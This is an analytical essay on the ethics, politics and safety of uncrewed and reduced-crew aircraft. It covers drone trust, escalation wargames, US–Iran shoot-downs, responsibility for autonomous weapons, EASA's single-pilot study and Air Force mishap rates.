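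The third premise, about capability, has to be checked for each mission. An uncrewed aircraft may be better than a crewed one at watching a road for 20 hours. The premise is harder to defend for air combat, because of jamming and ambiguous situations. It is also disputed for close air support, which means attacking an enemy near friendly troops.

### Whether troops on the ground trust drones

The political scientists Macdonald and Schneider (2018) point out in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* that conversations about drones often focus on what the machines can do. They surveyed and interviewed American ground controllers, who direct air strikes near friendly troops, to find out whether the controllers trusted drones. The controllers tended to prefer crewed aircraft.

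Some controllers were concerned about equipment. A drone's pilot sees sharp video of a small area, while a pilot in a cockpit can look around and see the wider scene, which matters when friendly and enemy troops are close together. Other controllers doubted the people flying the drones, whom they pictured as gamers drinking coffee far from the battlefield, with no emotional connection to the troops below. On this view, a pilot's exposure to danger is useful because it makes the pilot take the situation as seriously as the people on the ground do.

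People who knew drone operations criticised the survey. In a rebuttal published by War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, they pointed out that none of the interviewees quoted had referred to actual experience with drones. They added that Macdonald and Schneider had not specified how many of the people they surveyed had ever called in close air support from a drone. They described drone crews as deeply engaged in their missions, with emotional and physical reactions to what they saw, and as most passionate about protecting troops under attack.

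Critics also pointed to the battle for Raqqa in Syria, where a unit commander spoke of endless demand for close air support from MQ-1 and MQ-9 drones. War on the Rocks took this as evidence that troops preferred drones, since other aircraft were available, and suggested that the survey might already be out of date. But the commander's remark came from an Air Force news release, and troops may ask for drones because drones can stay overhead longer, so the demand does not show whom the troops would trust to drop a bomb 100 metres away from them.

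In a reply, the Washington think tank CNAS (2018) accepted that the narrow view was a problem but drew the opposite conclusion, that the United States should build better drones. This seems right about cameras, but distrust of a distant pilot is harder to fix with engineering. The survey is better evidence of that distrust than of how well drone crews perform. Even unfounded distrust matters, because a controller who doubts the aircraft overhead may wait for another one while troops are under fire.

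### Whether riskless force makes war easier to start

Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, raised a more basic objection in "The Paradox of Riskless Warfare" (2002). Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have personally done nothing wrong. Kahn argued that they may do so because each side puts the other at risk and so acts in self-defence. In his view, a side that can kill without facing any danger loses that justification. Its use of force comes to resemble policing, and police may not kill people merely for belonging to the other side.

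One reply to Kahn is that a drone's target may still threaten somebody, such as troops on the ground or civilians in a nearby town. Crews of high-flying bombers and long-range artillery have also often faced enemies who could not hit back. Unless Kahn's argument rules out those attacks too, it needs another reason to single out drones.

The claim that riskless force makes war more frequent is about politics, and it can be true even if Kahn is wrong about the permission to kill. Suppose a leader values a strike at 10, and counts 4 against it for money and diplomatic trouble and 8 for expected crew casualties. The leader holds back because the drawbacks total 12. Without a crew they fall to 4, and the strike looks worthwhile. In *Riskless War*, Peifer (2009) wrote of the "lure of limited war", and John Kaag and Sarah Kreps later argued that leaders resort to force more easily when it appears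 to have no drawbacks.

Strawser considered this objection too. *The Morality of Killing* (2012), a blog post that regards it as the main reason to oppose drones, quotes him as conceding that drones could lower the costs of going to war. He answered that such predictions are too uncertain to outweigh the duty to people in danger now. The objection would also count against body armour and better field hospitals, which nobody wants to give up to deter war. And a lower barrier can be good when fear of casualties would otherwise stop a government from preventing a massacre.

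Strawser's answer works better for a commander than for a government. A squadron commander who must fly a mission tomorrow has no influence over how often the country goes to war, and should protect the crew. A legislature deciding whether to buy 1,000 uncrewed jets does have that influence, so it can reasonably ask what future leaders will do with the jets, and can require approval for strikes even when no pilot is at risk.

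Research on attitudes suggests that drones lower the barrier to using force. Studies reviewed in *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) found that US presidents, national security officials and the American public were more likely to support deploying drones than crewed aircraft. However, the barrier is lower only if people approve strikes that they would otherwise have rejected. People who have already decided on a strike may simply prefer to use a drone, in which case no extra force is used. An experiment can separate these two explanations by asking one group to choose between a drone strike and no strike, and another group to choose between a crewed strike and no strike.

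The war with Iran gives some idea of how commanders behave. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) counted 81 American aircraft reported lost or damaged by early October, of which 49 were uncrewed, including at least 45 MQ-9 Reapers. Six aircrew died when a KC-135 tanker crashed in Iraq.

Commanders would probably have sent far fewer crewed aircraft, or none, into the airspace where the 45 Reapers flew. Multiplying 45 by a crew of two, which gives up to 90 people saved from death or capture, therefore probably overstates the number saved. Some of the flights happened only because there was no crew to lose, as both Strawser's supporters and the critics of riskless war would expect.

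### What players did after a shoot-down

Drones may also affect whether a small clash grows into a larger one. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, proposed that using drones makes escalation less likely, because losing one does little harm and provokes little anger, so leaders feel less need to retaliate. He calls this "remote-controlled restraint".

To test it, Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team played a planning staff advising a senior American commander and had 30 minutes to respond to a crisis between an American ally, Dakastan, and its neighbour, Katunia, both invented. In every game, a Katunian missile brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. For four teams the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, and for the other three it was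 an MC-12, whose crew of four died.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that had lost a drone recommended strikes. They chose diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, a higher state of alert or a show of force, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator".

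Seven games is a very small sample, but every team in the crewed group recommended strikes and no other team did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance of all three being in the crewed group would have been 1 in 35, or about 3%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result does not show how large the difference would be in a real crisis.

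The discussions were less one-sided than the results. Several drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks. One planned to send fighters to escort later drone flights, which would have put pilots at risk to protect drones. The teams that had lost a crew tried to limit their retaliation, for example by striking a single missile site or choosing hangars where few people were likely to be. Most players talked more about preventing future attacks than about punishment.

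An important weakness of the games is that the teams with a crewed aircraft had also lost four people, so they may have been responding to the deaths rather than the type of aircraft. Lin-Greenberg therefore ran a survey experiment with 158 US military officers, which varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they supported stronger retaliation for a crewed aircraft than for a drone, even when the pilot survived. However, these were American officers making hypothetical choices, and elected leaders, who also have to consider voters, might respond differently.

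Switching to drones could cause more escalations overall, even if each shoot-down draws a milder response. Leaders may send drones on more flights, and Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that players might be more prone to shoot at them. Suppose a country loses one crewed aircraft a year near a disputed border, with a 50% chance that the loss leads to wider fighting. If it switches to drones and loses eight a year, each with a 10% chance, the expected number of escalations rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Drones reduce the expected total only if the chance of escalation per shoot-down falls by a larger factor than the number of shoot-downs rises, and nobody has good estimates of either.

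### Iran in 2019 and 2026

Real cases lack the controls of a wargame, but the decisions in them have real consequences. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, writing that they would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack. Trump said that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference". The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) also concluded that the shoot-down did not start a broader war because the drone had no crew. Iran said that it had chosen not to fire at a crewed American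 patrol aircraft nearby, which, if true, means that it distinguished between crewed and uncrewed aircraft before the United States did.

The contrast was much weaker in 2026:

| Shoot-down by Iran | People aboard | American response |
|---|---|---|
| RQ-4 Global Hawk, June 2019 | None | Cyberattack, after Trump called off air strikes |
| MQ-1 drone, May 2026 | None | Air strikes |
| AH-64 Apache helicopter, June 2026 | Two, both uninjured | Air strikes |

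In May, American aircraft hit Iranian air defences, a ground control station and two attack drones. CENTCOM's *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026) described the strikes as a response to Iranian actions "that included" the loss of the MQ-1, so the drone was only one of the reasons. Michigan Public's *U.S. bombs Iranian military sites, then downs missiles Tehran fired at troops* (2026) reported that Iran then fired missiles at American troops in Kuwait. Although the MQ-1 had no crew aboard, its loss contributed to a round of retaliation that put people in danger.

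About a week later the Apache went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and a drone boat picked up both aviators. Trump said that the United States "must, of necessity, respond", and strikes on Iran began the next day (Gambrell, Superville and Toropin, 2026, *U.S. says it has begun strikes against Iran*). Axios' *Trump vows response after Iran downs U.S. helicopter* (2026) reported that investigators had not determined whether the Iranians hit the helicopter intentionally. The U.S. response fits the survey of officers, who wanted stronger retaliation for a crewed aircraft even when the pilot was safe.

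2019 and 2026 most likely differed because in 2026 the two countries were already at war, under a ceasefire that both kept breaking. American forces had targets ready and had recently struck Iran many times, so another strike was a smaller step. Lin-Greenberg had also warned that repeated attacks on drones could provoke stronger responses. Restraint after the loss of a drone therefore seems more likely in a first clash between countries at peace than during a war.

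In another case, which is still developing, an F-16 went down over the strait on December 4, 2026, and a drone boat again helped to rescue the pilot. The Korea Times' *F-16 fighter jet goes down over the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Trump did not yet know whether Iran had hit the aircraft or it had failed.

### Who answers for what software does

When a remote pilot fires a missile, a person has still chosen the target and pulled the trigger. The remote pilot is safer than a pilot in a cockpit and may have a different view of the scene, but investigators can ask either pilot what they saw, what their orders were and why they fired. If software chose the target, there may be nobody who can explain what it detected or why the missile was fired.

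Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, made this the basis of an argument against autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). Sparrow held that an army may fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Suppose that an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own that no person gave it. Sparrow considered who might be responsible:

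- The designers may have warned the military that the system could make mistakes. If it learns from experience, they also could not have predicted everything it would do.
- The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. The more the aircraft decides for itself, the less its actions follow from the commander's orders.
- The machine made the choice, but punishing a machine makes no sense.

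Sparrow concluded that using a weapon is wrong if no one can fairly be blamed for what it does. Blame is harder to assign when the weapon's software learns than when it follows written rules, because an engineer can trace a bad rule to the person who wrote it.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that commanders and designers remain answerable for their own decisions, even if they did not make the final decision to strike. A commander who sends an aircraft into a city knowing that its software often confuses buses with troop carriers is reckless, even though nobody could predict which bus it would hit. A designer who hides a poor test result is responsible for what follows. Armies already judge artillery fire this way. A gunner cannot know where each shell will land, but does know how widely shells scatter and must not fire if protected people are in the area where they could land.

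This reply covers most of the cases that people worry about, but not the case where the designers tested the software properly, the commander used it within its limits and it still killed the wrong people. But wrongful deaths with nobody to blame also occur without autonomous weapons. A pilot may reasonably mistake one vehicle for another, and we call the result a tragic accident without concluding that nobody should have flown. To rule out autonomous weapons altogether, Sparrow needs the stronger claim that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death in war.

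In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that the crucial test is whether the technology redistributes risk fairly, not responsibility, and that some autonomous weapons would pass. An air force that spared its pilots by exposing villagers to more errors would shift the danger onto people who never agreed to bear it. If the software made fewer errors than pilots do, both groups would be safer. A simple reading of Strawser's principle overlooks the risk to civilians because the principle starts from what commanders owe to the people they command.

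Strawser did not extend the case for remotely piloted aircraft to autonomous ones. Speaking to UConn Today in *Zeroing in on Drones*, Strawser rejected the idea that taking the human out of the decision to strike would be an improvement, and insisted on a human agent "who's morally responsible". These positions are consistent because taking the pilot out of the aircraft removes a danger to the pilot, while taking the remote operator out of the decision offers no similar protection to someone already far from the fight. Autonomy needs a different justification, such as faster reactions, fewer mistakes or the ability to continue when jamming cuts the link.

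Keeping a person in the decision, as American policy on human judgment is meant to do, does not by itself ensure responsibility. Horowitz and colleagues warned of automation bias, in which people defer to a system instead of using their own judgment. An F-22 pilot with three seconds to approve a CCA's target may be unable to check it and have good reason to trust a machine that has been right before. If the target turns out to be an airliner, that pilot is the easiest person to blame and perhaps had the least control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

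A fairer arrangement would share responsibility among the people who made decisions before the flight. Someone chose where the software could attack, which kinds of target it could attack and what confidence level it needed before firing. Someone else tested the software and accepted its remaining errors. If the military records each of those choices and who made it, investigators can find out who accepted which risk. If a CCA's mission software changes between flights, they would also need to know which version was flying and who had approved it.

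## Tankers, cargo aircraft and airliners: how many pilots are needed

A fighter such as the F-22 flies with one pilot, but almost every tanker, military transport and airliner flies with at least two. Aircraft manufacturers want to let one airline pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, and the US Air Force has tried flying a tanker with a single pilot at the controls. Whether this is safe depends on what the second pilot does and whether anything else can do it.

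### What two pilots do for each other

Two pilots divide the work. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, mostly by setting the autopilot. The pilot monitoring talks to air traffic control, reads out checklists and watches the other pilot's actions. In an emergency, one can concentrate on flying while the other deals with the failure.

Two pilots also check each other. Suppose a controller tells the crew to turn to heading 240, and the pilot repeats "240" but enters 340. The controller has heard the right answer and will not notice the error until the aircraft turns the wrong way. A second pilot can see the wrong setting at once. Cross-checks matter most before an irreversible step. For example, if one of two engines catches fire and the pilot shuts down the other by mistake, the aircraft may lose both.

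The second pilot can also take over if the first falls ill. A collapse is obvious, but a pilot who is confused or short of oxygen may still sit upright and answer. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) describes how airlines teach pilots to be very suspicious of a colleague who does not respond properly to two spoken messages. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and some took four minutes.

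Pilots become medically incapacitated in flight less than once in two million flight hours. Aviation doctors can accept even a somewhat higher risk because there are two pilots. Under their "1% rule", a pilot may fly in a two-pilot crew if the chance of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1% a year, or roughly one in a million per hour. Suppose that a tenth of flying time is close enough to the ground for a collapse to be critical, and that the other pilot fails to recover the aircraft in one such case out of 100. The chance of a crash per hour is then:

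10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹

That is one in a billion. With no second pilot and no system able to land the aircraft, almost any collapse, at any point in the flight, would be fatal, so the chance would be close to one in a million, a thousand times higher. These are round numbers, but they show that much of the safety comes from the second pilot and little from medical screening.

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American data on pilot incapacitation from 1980 to 1989. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in aircraft with one pilot. Scheduled airline flights had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. These figures may exaggerate the contrast, because the accident records might omit lone pilots who fell ill but managed to land.

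Milder impairment is much more common. Roelen, Simons and colleagues surveyed 6,300 pilots, mostly through European airlines and unions, who reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. They mentioned fatigue most often. The figure is unreliable because pilots were recalling whole careers and a few gave enormous numbers, one equivalent to 160 cases a year. Pilots who want stricter limits on working hours also had a reason to report fatigue. Even if the true rate is a tenth of this, pilots are far more likely to have a tired colleague than an unconscious one.

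### From two pilots to none

There are several ways to fly a large aircraft with fewer than two pilots in the cockpit:

| Arrangement | Who flies | What happens if that person collapses |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot in cruise | One pilot, while another sleeps on board | The sleeping pilot wakes and takes over |
| One pilot throughout | One pilot from take-off to landing | Software or someone on the ground must land the aircraft |
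| Remote pilot | A person on the ground | Another operator takes over, or software does |
| No pilot | Software | There is no pilot to collapse |

European rules allow none of these for airliners. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires two pilots at the controls on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. It makes an exception for "controlled rest", in which one pilot naps in the seat for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to recover. At one airline studied by Hilditch et al. (2020), pilots took these naps on 63% of flights shorter than ten hours. Manufacturers propose longer breaks, with one pilot off duty for about two and a half hours at a time.

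Having one pilot throughout is a much larger change. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck considered four versions of it and found problems with each:

- **Changing nothing but the rule.** Small aircraft already fly with one pilot, but regulators accept a lower level of safety for them.
- **Training someone else on board**, such as a flight attendant, as a reserve pilot. That person would have to be on every flight and keep in practice.
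- **Replacing the second pilot with automation.** Software can check predictable tasks, but not every decision.
- **Replacing the second pilot with someone on the ground.** One ground operator per aircraft saves nobody's work. An operator who watches several aircraft may be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded, and needs a data link that an enemy or criminal cannot cut.

In any version of single-pilot operation, an airliner needs almost as much automation as it would with no pilot, because it has to cope if its only pilot collapses, perhaps during take-off. It would have to abort the take-off, or complete it, choose an airport, fly there and land. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that the aircraft must therefore be able to fly itself, and that the pilot would add value mainly by making decisions when something unforeseen happened.

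### The European study

In June 2025 EASA published the results of a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre with the German Aerospace Center and other partners. The study's main question, set out in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025), was whether flying with one pilot in cruise could be as safe as flying with two. The researchers considered about 25 situations a crew may face, from routine radio calls to a fuel leak, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They used earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, the survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

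Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit to "rest" and the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger became ill, seemed to recover and then got worse, while bad weather closed the most convenient airport, Lisbon. In the other, one hydraulic system overheated over the Atlantic, and a second system failed as the captain returned.

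In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was fully back on duty. The crew later changed four of those choices. One pilot had picked Lisbon without noticing that it was closed, and realised the mistake while explaining the decision to the captain. Evidently, just having to explain the situation to a colleague can help a pilot.

Two pilots can also agree on a doubtful plan. After the hydraulic failures, three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, although it still worked, and so ruled out the nearer runways. Flying on to London meant about another hour in the air, despite a displayed instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not establish whether these crews had forgotten about reverse thrust or were deliberately leaving a margin.

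The pilots flying alone rated their mental workload from 0 to 10. The median was 3 for the sick passenger and 7.9 for the hydraulic failures, which two pilots rated 10 and two rated 0. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because an alarm sounded. Several said the failures would have been far harder to handle in an older, less automated aircraft.

The captains were supposed to do nothing for 15 minutes after being called, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor judgement that follow waking. In 11 of the 18 runs they joined in early. They had been awake in a briefing room or coffee bar, so their help was probably useful. But a captain who had just woken might feel equally ready and be wrong, because sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes and people judge their own recovery badly.

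*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a second experiment, which used real sleep. Five crews arrived at a simulator at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep on average. Two crews completed a two-and-a-half-hour solo period. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the lone pilot had to wake the colleague, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

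The newly woken crews were about as fast as the others at the urgent steps. They pressed the engine's fire button after an average of 1.0 minute, compared with 0.9 minutes for crews who had been back together for 40 minutes. But one pilot who had just woken felt unfit to help, so the captain had to do both jobs and check his own work.

The pilots who stayed awake may have been the greater danger. Four of the five reported high fatigue while alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They were not allowed the coffee and snacks they would normally have had. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake throughout, so the experiment cannot separate the fatigue caused by being alone from that caused by starting work at three in the morning.

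The rest of the risk assessment identified hazards that better training would not remove:

- **Noticing incapacitation.** Researchers found no sensor that could match a colleague in the next seat. Sunglasses can confuse eye trackers, and a system that waits for the pilot to touch a control learns little in cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but cargo flights may have no cabin crew.
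- **Loss of cabin pressure.** At 35,000 feet a person may have only 15 seconds of clear thought. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time.
- **Going to the toilet.** Healthy pilots go about every two hours, but the lone pilot could not leave for two and a half. In an emergency of this kind, the only person in the cockpit might be someone who had just woken up.

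Deciding whether to wake the sleeping pilot resembles deciding whether to abort, because the lone pilot can call for help needlessly or too late. In the sick-passenger scenario, pilots called the captain between about 12 and 38 minutes into the run, and those who called early had less work to do alone. Nearly all the pilots said that on a real flight they would feel some pressure not to wake a colleague, especially a captain, without a good reason.

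### "Not demonstrated" and "more dangerous"

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for flying with one pilot in cruise. That is weaker than saying the practice would cause more accidents. Regulators put the burden of proof on whoever wants the change, so a proposal can fail either because it is dangerous or because there is too little evidence that it is safe.

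Manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. The experiments were also far too small to measure rare accidents. If an arrangement ended in disaster in 15% of emergencies, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no disasters in 18 runs. Airlines need to rule out risks many thousands of times smaller than 15%.

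The finding still counts against the proposal because it identifies specific ways that losing the second pilot could cause harm, and for several of them neither the manufacturers nor the researchers had a remedy. That is a good reason to expect some added risk with today's cockpits, although the study does not estimate how much.

EASA said a "Smart Cockpit" might reopen the question in the longer term. It would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and protect against security threats. Manufacturers would first have to prove its benefits on ordinary flights with two pilots. EASA had begun a rulemaking task to allow one pilot in cruise, but its 2025 safety plan redirected the work towards introducing these technologies in two-pilot cockpits.

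This order makes sense, because a drowsiness detector can also save lives on flights with two pilots. But years of such flights will not fully answer the question, since a pilot with a colleague in the next seat is less bored and less busy than one flying alone. Someone will eventually have to test the arrangement itself, with more crews and real sleep.

### Manufacturers and unions

Airbus has promoted having one pilot in cruise as an ambition for long-haul flights. It argues that automation can support a lone pilot, and its design aims include simpler controls, better help with failures and a safe way for the pilot to take a toilet break. Airbus would benefit from selling an aircraft that needs fewer pilots, and airlines would save on pilots' pay.

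Pilots' unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association in North America and the European Cockpit Association, oppose both forms of reduced crew. They argue that the second pilot is essential to safety and that the proposals are mainly about saving money. The unions would lose members and bargaining power if each flight needed fewer pilots. But pilots also risk their own lives in a crash and have seen their colleagues' mistakes at close range, so the unions' self-interest is not enough reason to dismiss their argument.

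Very long flights carry extra pilots because the law limits how long each may work. Zon and Roelen expected those limits to stay the same, so they found no clear saving for airlines, only the cost of new systems and training. Airlines would save money if regulators let two pilots take turns sleeping on routes that now need three or four.

Some pilots in the A350 trials worried about this. If a flight could legally reach its destination only because each pilot had slept, waking one early might leave the crew without enough permitted hours and force them to land somewhere else. The version that saved the most money would then put the most pressure on a lone pilot not to call for help.

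### Military tankers and transports

In October 2022 the US Air Force flew a KC-46 tanker with one pilot instead of the usual two, plus a boom operator, who steers the pipe that passes fuel to other aircraft. The flight showed that one pilot could do the work on a planned mission. But because an instructor pilot was on board as a safety observer, it did not show what would happen if a lone pilot collapsed.

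The Air Force wanted to know whether it could get tankers into the air in a war when crews were scarce. If missiles are about to hit an airfield, a commander may have to choose between sending a tanker up with one pilot and losing it on the ground. The commander can reasonably accept a risk in that situation that an airline should never accept in peacetime.

Software may later take over some of the work. In 2024 the American company Merlin Labs agreed with the Air Force to develop and demonstrate its automation on the KC-135, a tanker that first flew in 1956. That year Merlin also won a contract worth up to $105 million from US Special Operations Command to do the same on the C-130J transport. Merlin intends its software to support crews at first, then to allow smaller crews, and eventually to fly the aircraft without a crew. Both agreements pay for development and testing and do not commit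 the military to removing pilots.

Automation has already reduced the C-130's crew. Older versions carried two pilots, a navigator, a flight engineer and a loadmaster, while the basic crew of a C-130J is two pilots and a loadmaster. Removing the navigator and engineer still left two people who could fly the aircraft, but removing a pilot would leave only one.

Uncrewed aircraft are further along in carrying fuel and freight than in carrying passengers. In 2021 a prototype of the US Navy's MQ-25 uncrewed tanker refuelled a crewed fighter in flight. Between 2011 and 2014 the US Marine Corps used two uncrewed K-MAX helicopters in Afghanistan to carry about 2,000 tonnes of supplies that would otherwise have needed crewed helicopters or trucks on mined roads. One crashed in 2013 after its load began to swing, but nobody was hurt.

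As of late 2026, uncrewed transport is most advanced for helicopters and small aircraft that carry freight. In 2022 a Black Hawk helicopter with nobody aboard carried medical supplies in an Army exercise and then landed to collect a simulated casualty. The Army's H-60Mx test helicopter continues this work. In civil projects, the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a small cargo aircraft, with nobody aboard in 2023, and the Chinese company Tengden first flew an uncrewed cargo aircraft with a two-tonne payload in 2024. For large tankers and transports, work is still mostly aimed at helping the crew or reducing its size.

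### Freight, troops and passengers

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck give the number of people on board as a main reason for requiring two pilots on large aircraft, since a crash can kill ten or a hundred times as many people as one in a small aircraft. This suggests that freight is the natural place to start removing pilots. But some of a crew's work protects people who are not on board:

| What a crew may have to do | Whom it protects | Needed if only freight is aboard? |
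|---|---|---|
| Deal with a sick or violent passenger | People aboard | No |
| Descend quickly when the cabin loses pressure | People aboard | No |
| Choose a suitable airport after a failure | People aboard and below | Yes |
| Keep a failing aircraft away from buildings | People below | Yes |
| Stay clear of other aircraft | People in other aircraft and below | Yes |
| Take over from a pilot who collapses | Everyone | Only if there is a pilot |

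A large freighter is as heavy as an airliner and carries as much fuel. In October 1992 a Boeing 747 freighter crashed into blocks of flats in Amsterdam, killing the four people aboard and 39 on the ground. Removing the crew from such an aircraft would not protect people on the ground unless the software flew at least as well as the crew. Removing the crew from a small cargo aircraft that flies over the sea or a desert is much easier to justify.

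Freighters are also an awkward place to try flying with one pilot, because there may be no cabin crew to check on that pilot or help in an emergency. The risk of a pilot collapsing is a strong argument against flying with only one, but removing both pilots at once would avoid it. The case for keeping any pilot therefore has to rest on what people do better than software, such as judging a situation that nobody foresaw. Records of how often pilots rescue flights, and how often they cause accidents, are better evidence of this than any study of sleep.

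An air force has much less to gain by removing the pilots when troops are aboard. If a transport carries two pilots and 98 other people, removing the pilots reduces the number at risk from 100 to 98, so expected deaths on board fall only if the chance of a fatal crash rises by less than about 2%. On a cargo flight with only the two pilots aboard, removing them eliminates deaths on board, whatever the crash rate. Strawser's duty to spare a crew unnecessary risk therefore supports uncrewed supply flights much more strongly than uncrewed troop transport.

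Soldiers and airline passengers also accept risk in different ways. A commander can order soldiers onto an aircraft with one pilot or none, and may be right to do so if the alternative is travelling on a mined road or leaving the wounded behind. The soldiers cannot easily refuse, so the commander has to compare the options honestly on their behalf. Passengers can refuse to fly, but they get only a slightly cheaper fare in return for any added risk. They also cannot tell from a ticket how safe an aircraft is, so they rely on a regulator to require proof of its safety.

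## Accident records of crewed and uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force's uncrewed aircraft have more serious accidents per flight hour than its crewed ones. This is weaker evidence for keeping pilots than it looks, because the two groups do different work and the Air Force takes more risks when no one is aboard. Airline records are also hard to use, because they include the accidents that pilots helped to cause but very few of those that pilots prevented.

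### Mishaps per 100,000 hours

The Air Force counts an accident as a Class A mishap if it kills someone or disables them totally and permanently, destroys an aircraft, or does at least $2.5 million of damage. To get a rate, it divides the number of mishaps by the hours flown. In fiscal year 2017 the MQ-9 Reaper had four Class A mishaps in a record 292,000 hours, according to Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018):

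4 ÷ 292,000 × 100,000 = 1.37 mishaps per 100,000 hours

With only four mishaps, luck has a large effect on the measured rate. A fleet with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.5 could plausibly have had four mishaps that year.

| Fleet | Fiscal years | Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All crewed aircraft | 2020 | 1.34 |
| All crewed aircraft | 2023 | 1.18 |
| All uncrewed aircraft | 2016 | 3.58 |
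| All uncrewed aircraft | 2023 | 2.91 |
| MQ-9 | 2017 | 1.37 |
| MQ-9 | 2015–2021 | Up to about 2.5 |
| F-16 | Whole service life | Between 3 and 4 |
| C-17 transport | 1991–2025 | About 1.3 |

The accident rates for all crewed and all uncrewed aircraft come from Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). In 2023 the uncrewed rate was about two and a half times the crewed rate.

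The last three rows are rough. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* gives an average of 7.2 Class A mishaps a year for the MQ-9 from 2015 to 2021. That is a rate of 2.5 if the fleet flew as much every year as in 2017. The true rate is lower if some of those mishaps happened on the ground, because the Air Force excludes ground accidents from its flight rates. For the C-17, Air Force Safety Center's *C-17 Flight Mishap History* (2026) lists 53 Class A mishaps, and the fleet has flown very roughly four million hours.

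The RQ-4 Global Hawk had only one Class A mishap between 2012 and 2017, but two more crashed in 2018 and 2021. Yearly accident rates are almost meaningless for a small fleet. If a fleet flies 20,000 hours a year, a single crash makes its rate for that year 5 per 100,000 flight hours, and a year without one makes it 0.

The Air Force's overall flight mishap rate in 2024 was the highest in a decade. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026) reports that in 2025 the service had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade. It had another 11 by late May 2026, the lowest rate of the 2020s so far.

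### Why the rates are hard to compare

Drones tend to fly long, straight routes. General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9, has counted 9.3 million hours over about 700,000 flights on its standard autopilot, or about 13 hours per flight. A fighter's training flight may last an hour and a half, and the pilot may spend much of it turning hard or flying low. Each hour of fighter flying is therefore more demanding, but drones take off and land much less often per hour flown, and many accidents happen during take-off and landing.

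Counting mishaps per flight instead of per hour can greatly change how aircraft compare. Suppose a fighter and a drone each have 2 mishaps per 100,000 hours. If the fighter's flights last 1.5 hours and the drone's last 13, the fighter has 3 mishaps per 100,000 flights and the drone has 26. Hours are a reasonable measure for an aircraft that watches a road all day. For a CCA, which has to take off and land about as often as the fighter it accompanies, flights may be a better measure.

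New aircraft also crash more. Between 2001 and 2005 the Air Force lost MQ-1 Predators at a rate of 14.2 per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 for the U-2, a crewed spy plane that had been flying since the 1950s. The rates for the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk all fell sharply as operators gained experience. The F-16's accident rate was also highest in its early years, so its lifetime rate overstates the danger of the present fleet. A fair comparison would match aircraft at the same age. The CCAs are still too new to have a meaningful rate.

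The definition of a Class A mishap has also changed. The damage threshold was $1 million in fiscal year 2009, when Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Flying Mishap Rate Is Down* reported an overall rate of 0.80. It was $2 million by 2015, according to the same magazine, and is now $2.5 million. An accident that did $1.5 million of damage would have met the threshold in 2009 but would not today. The Air Force does not count the destruction of a small drone as a Class A mishap unless the accident meets the cost or injury test.

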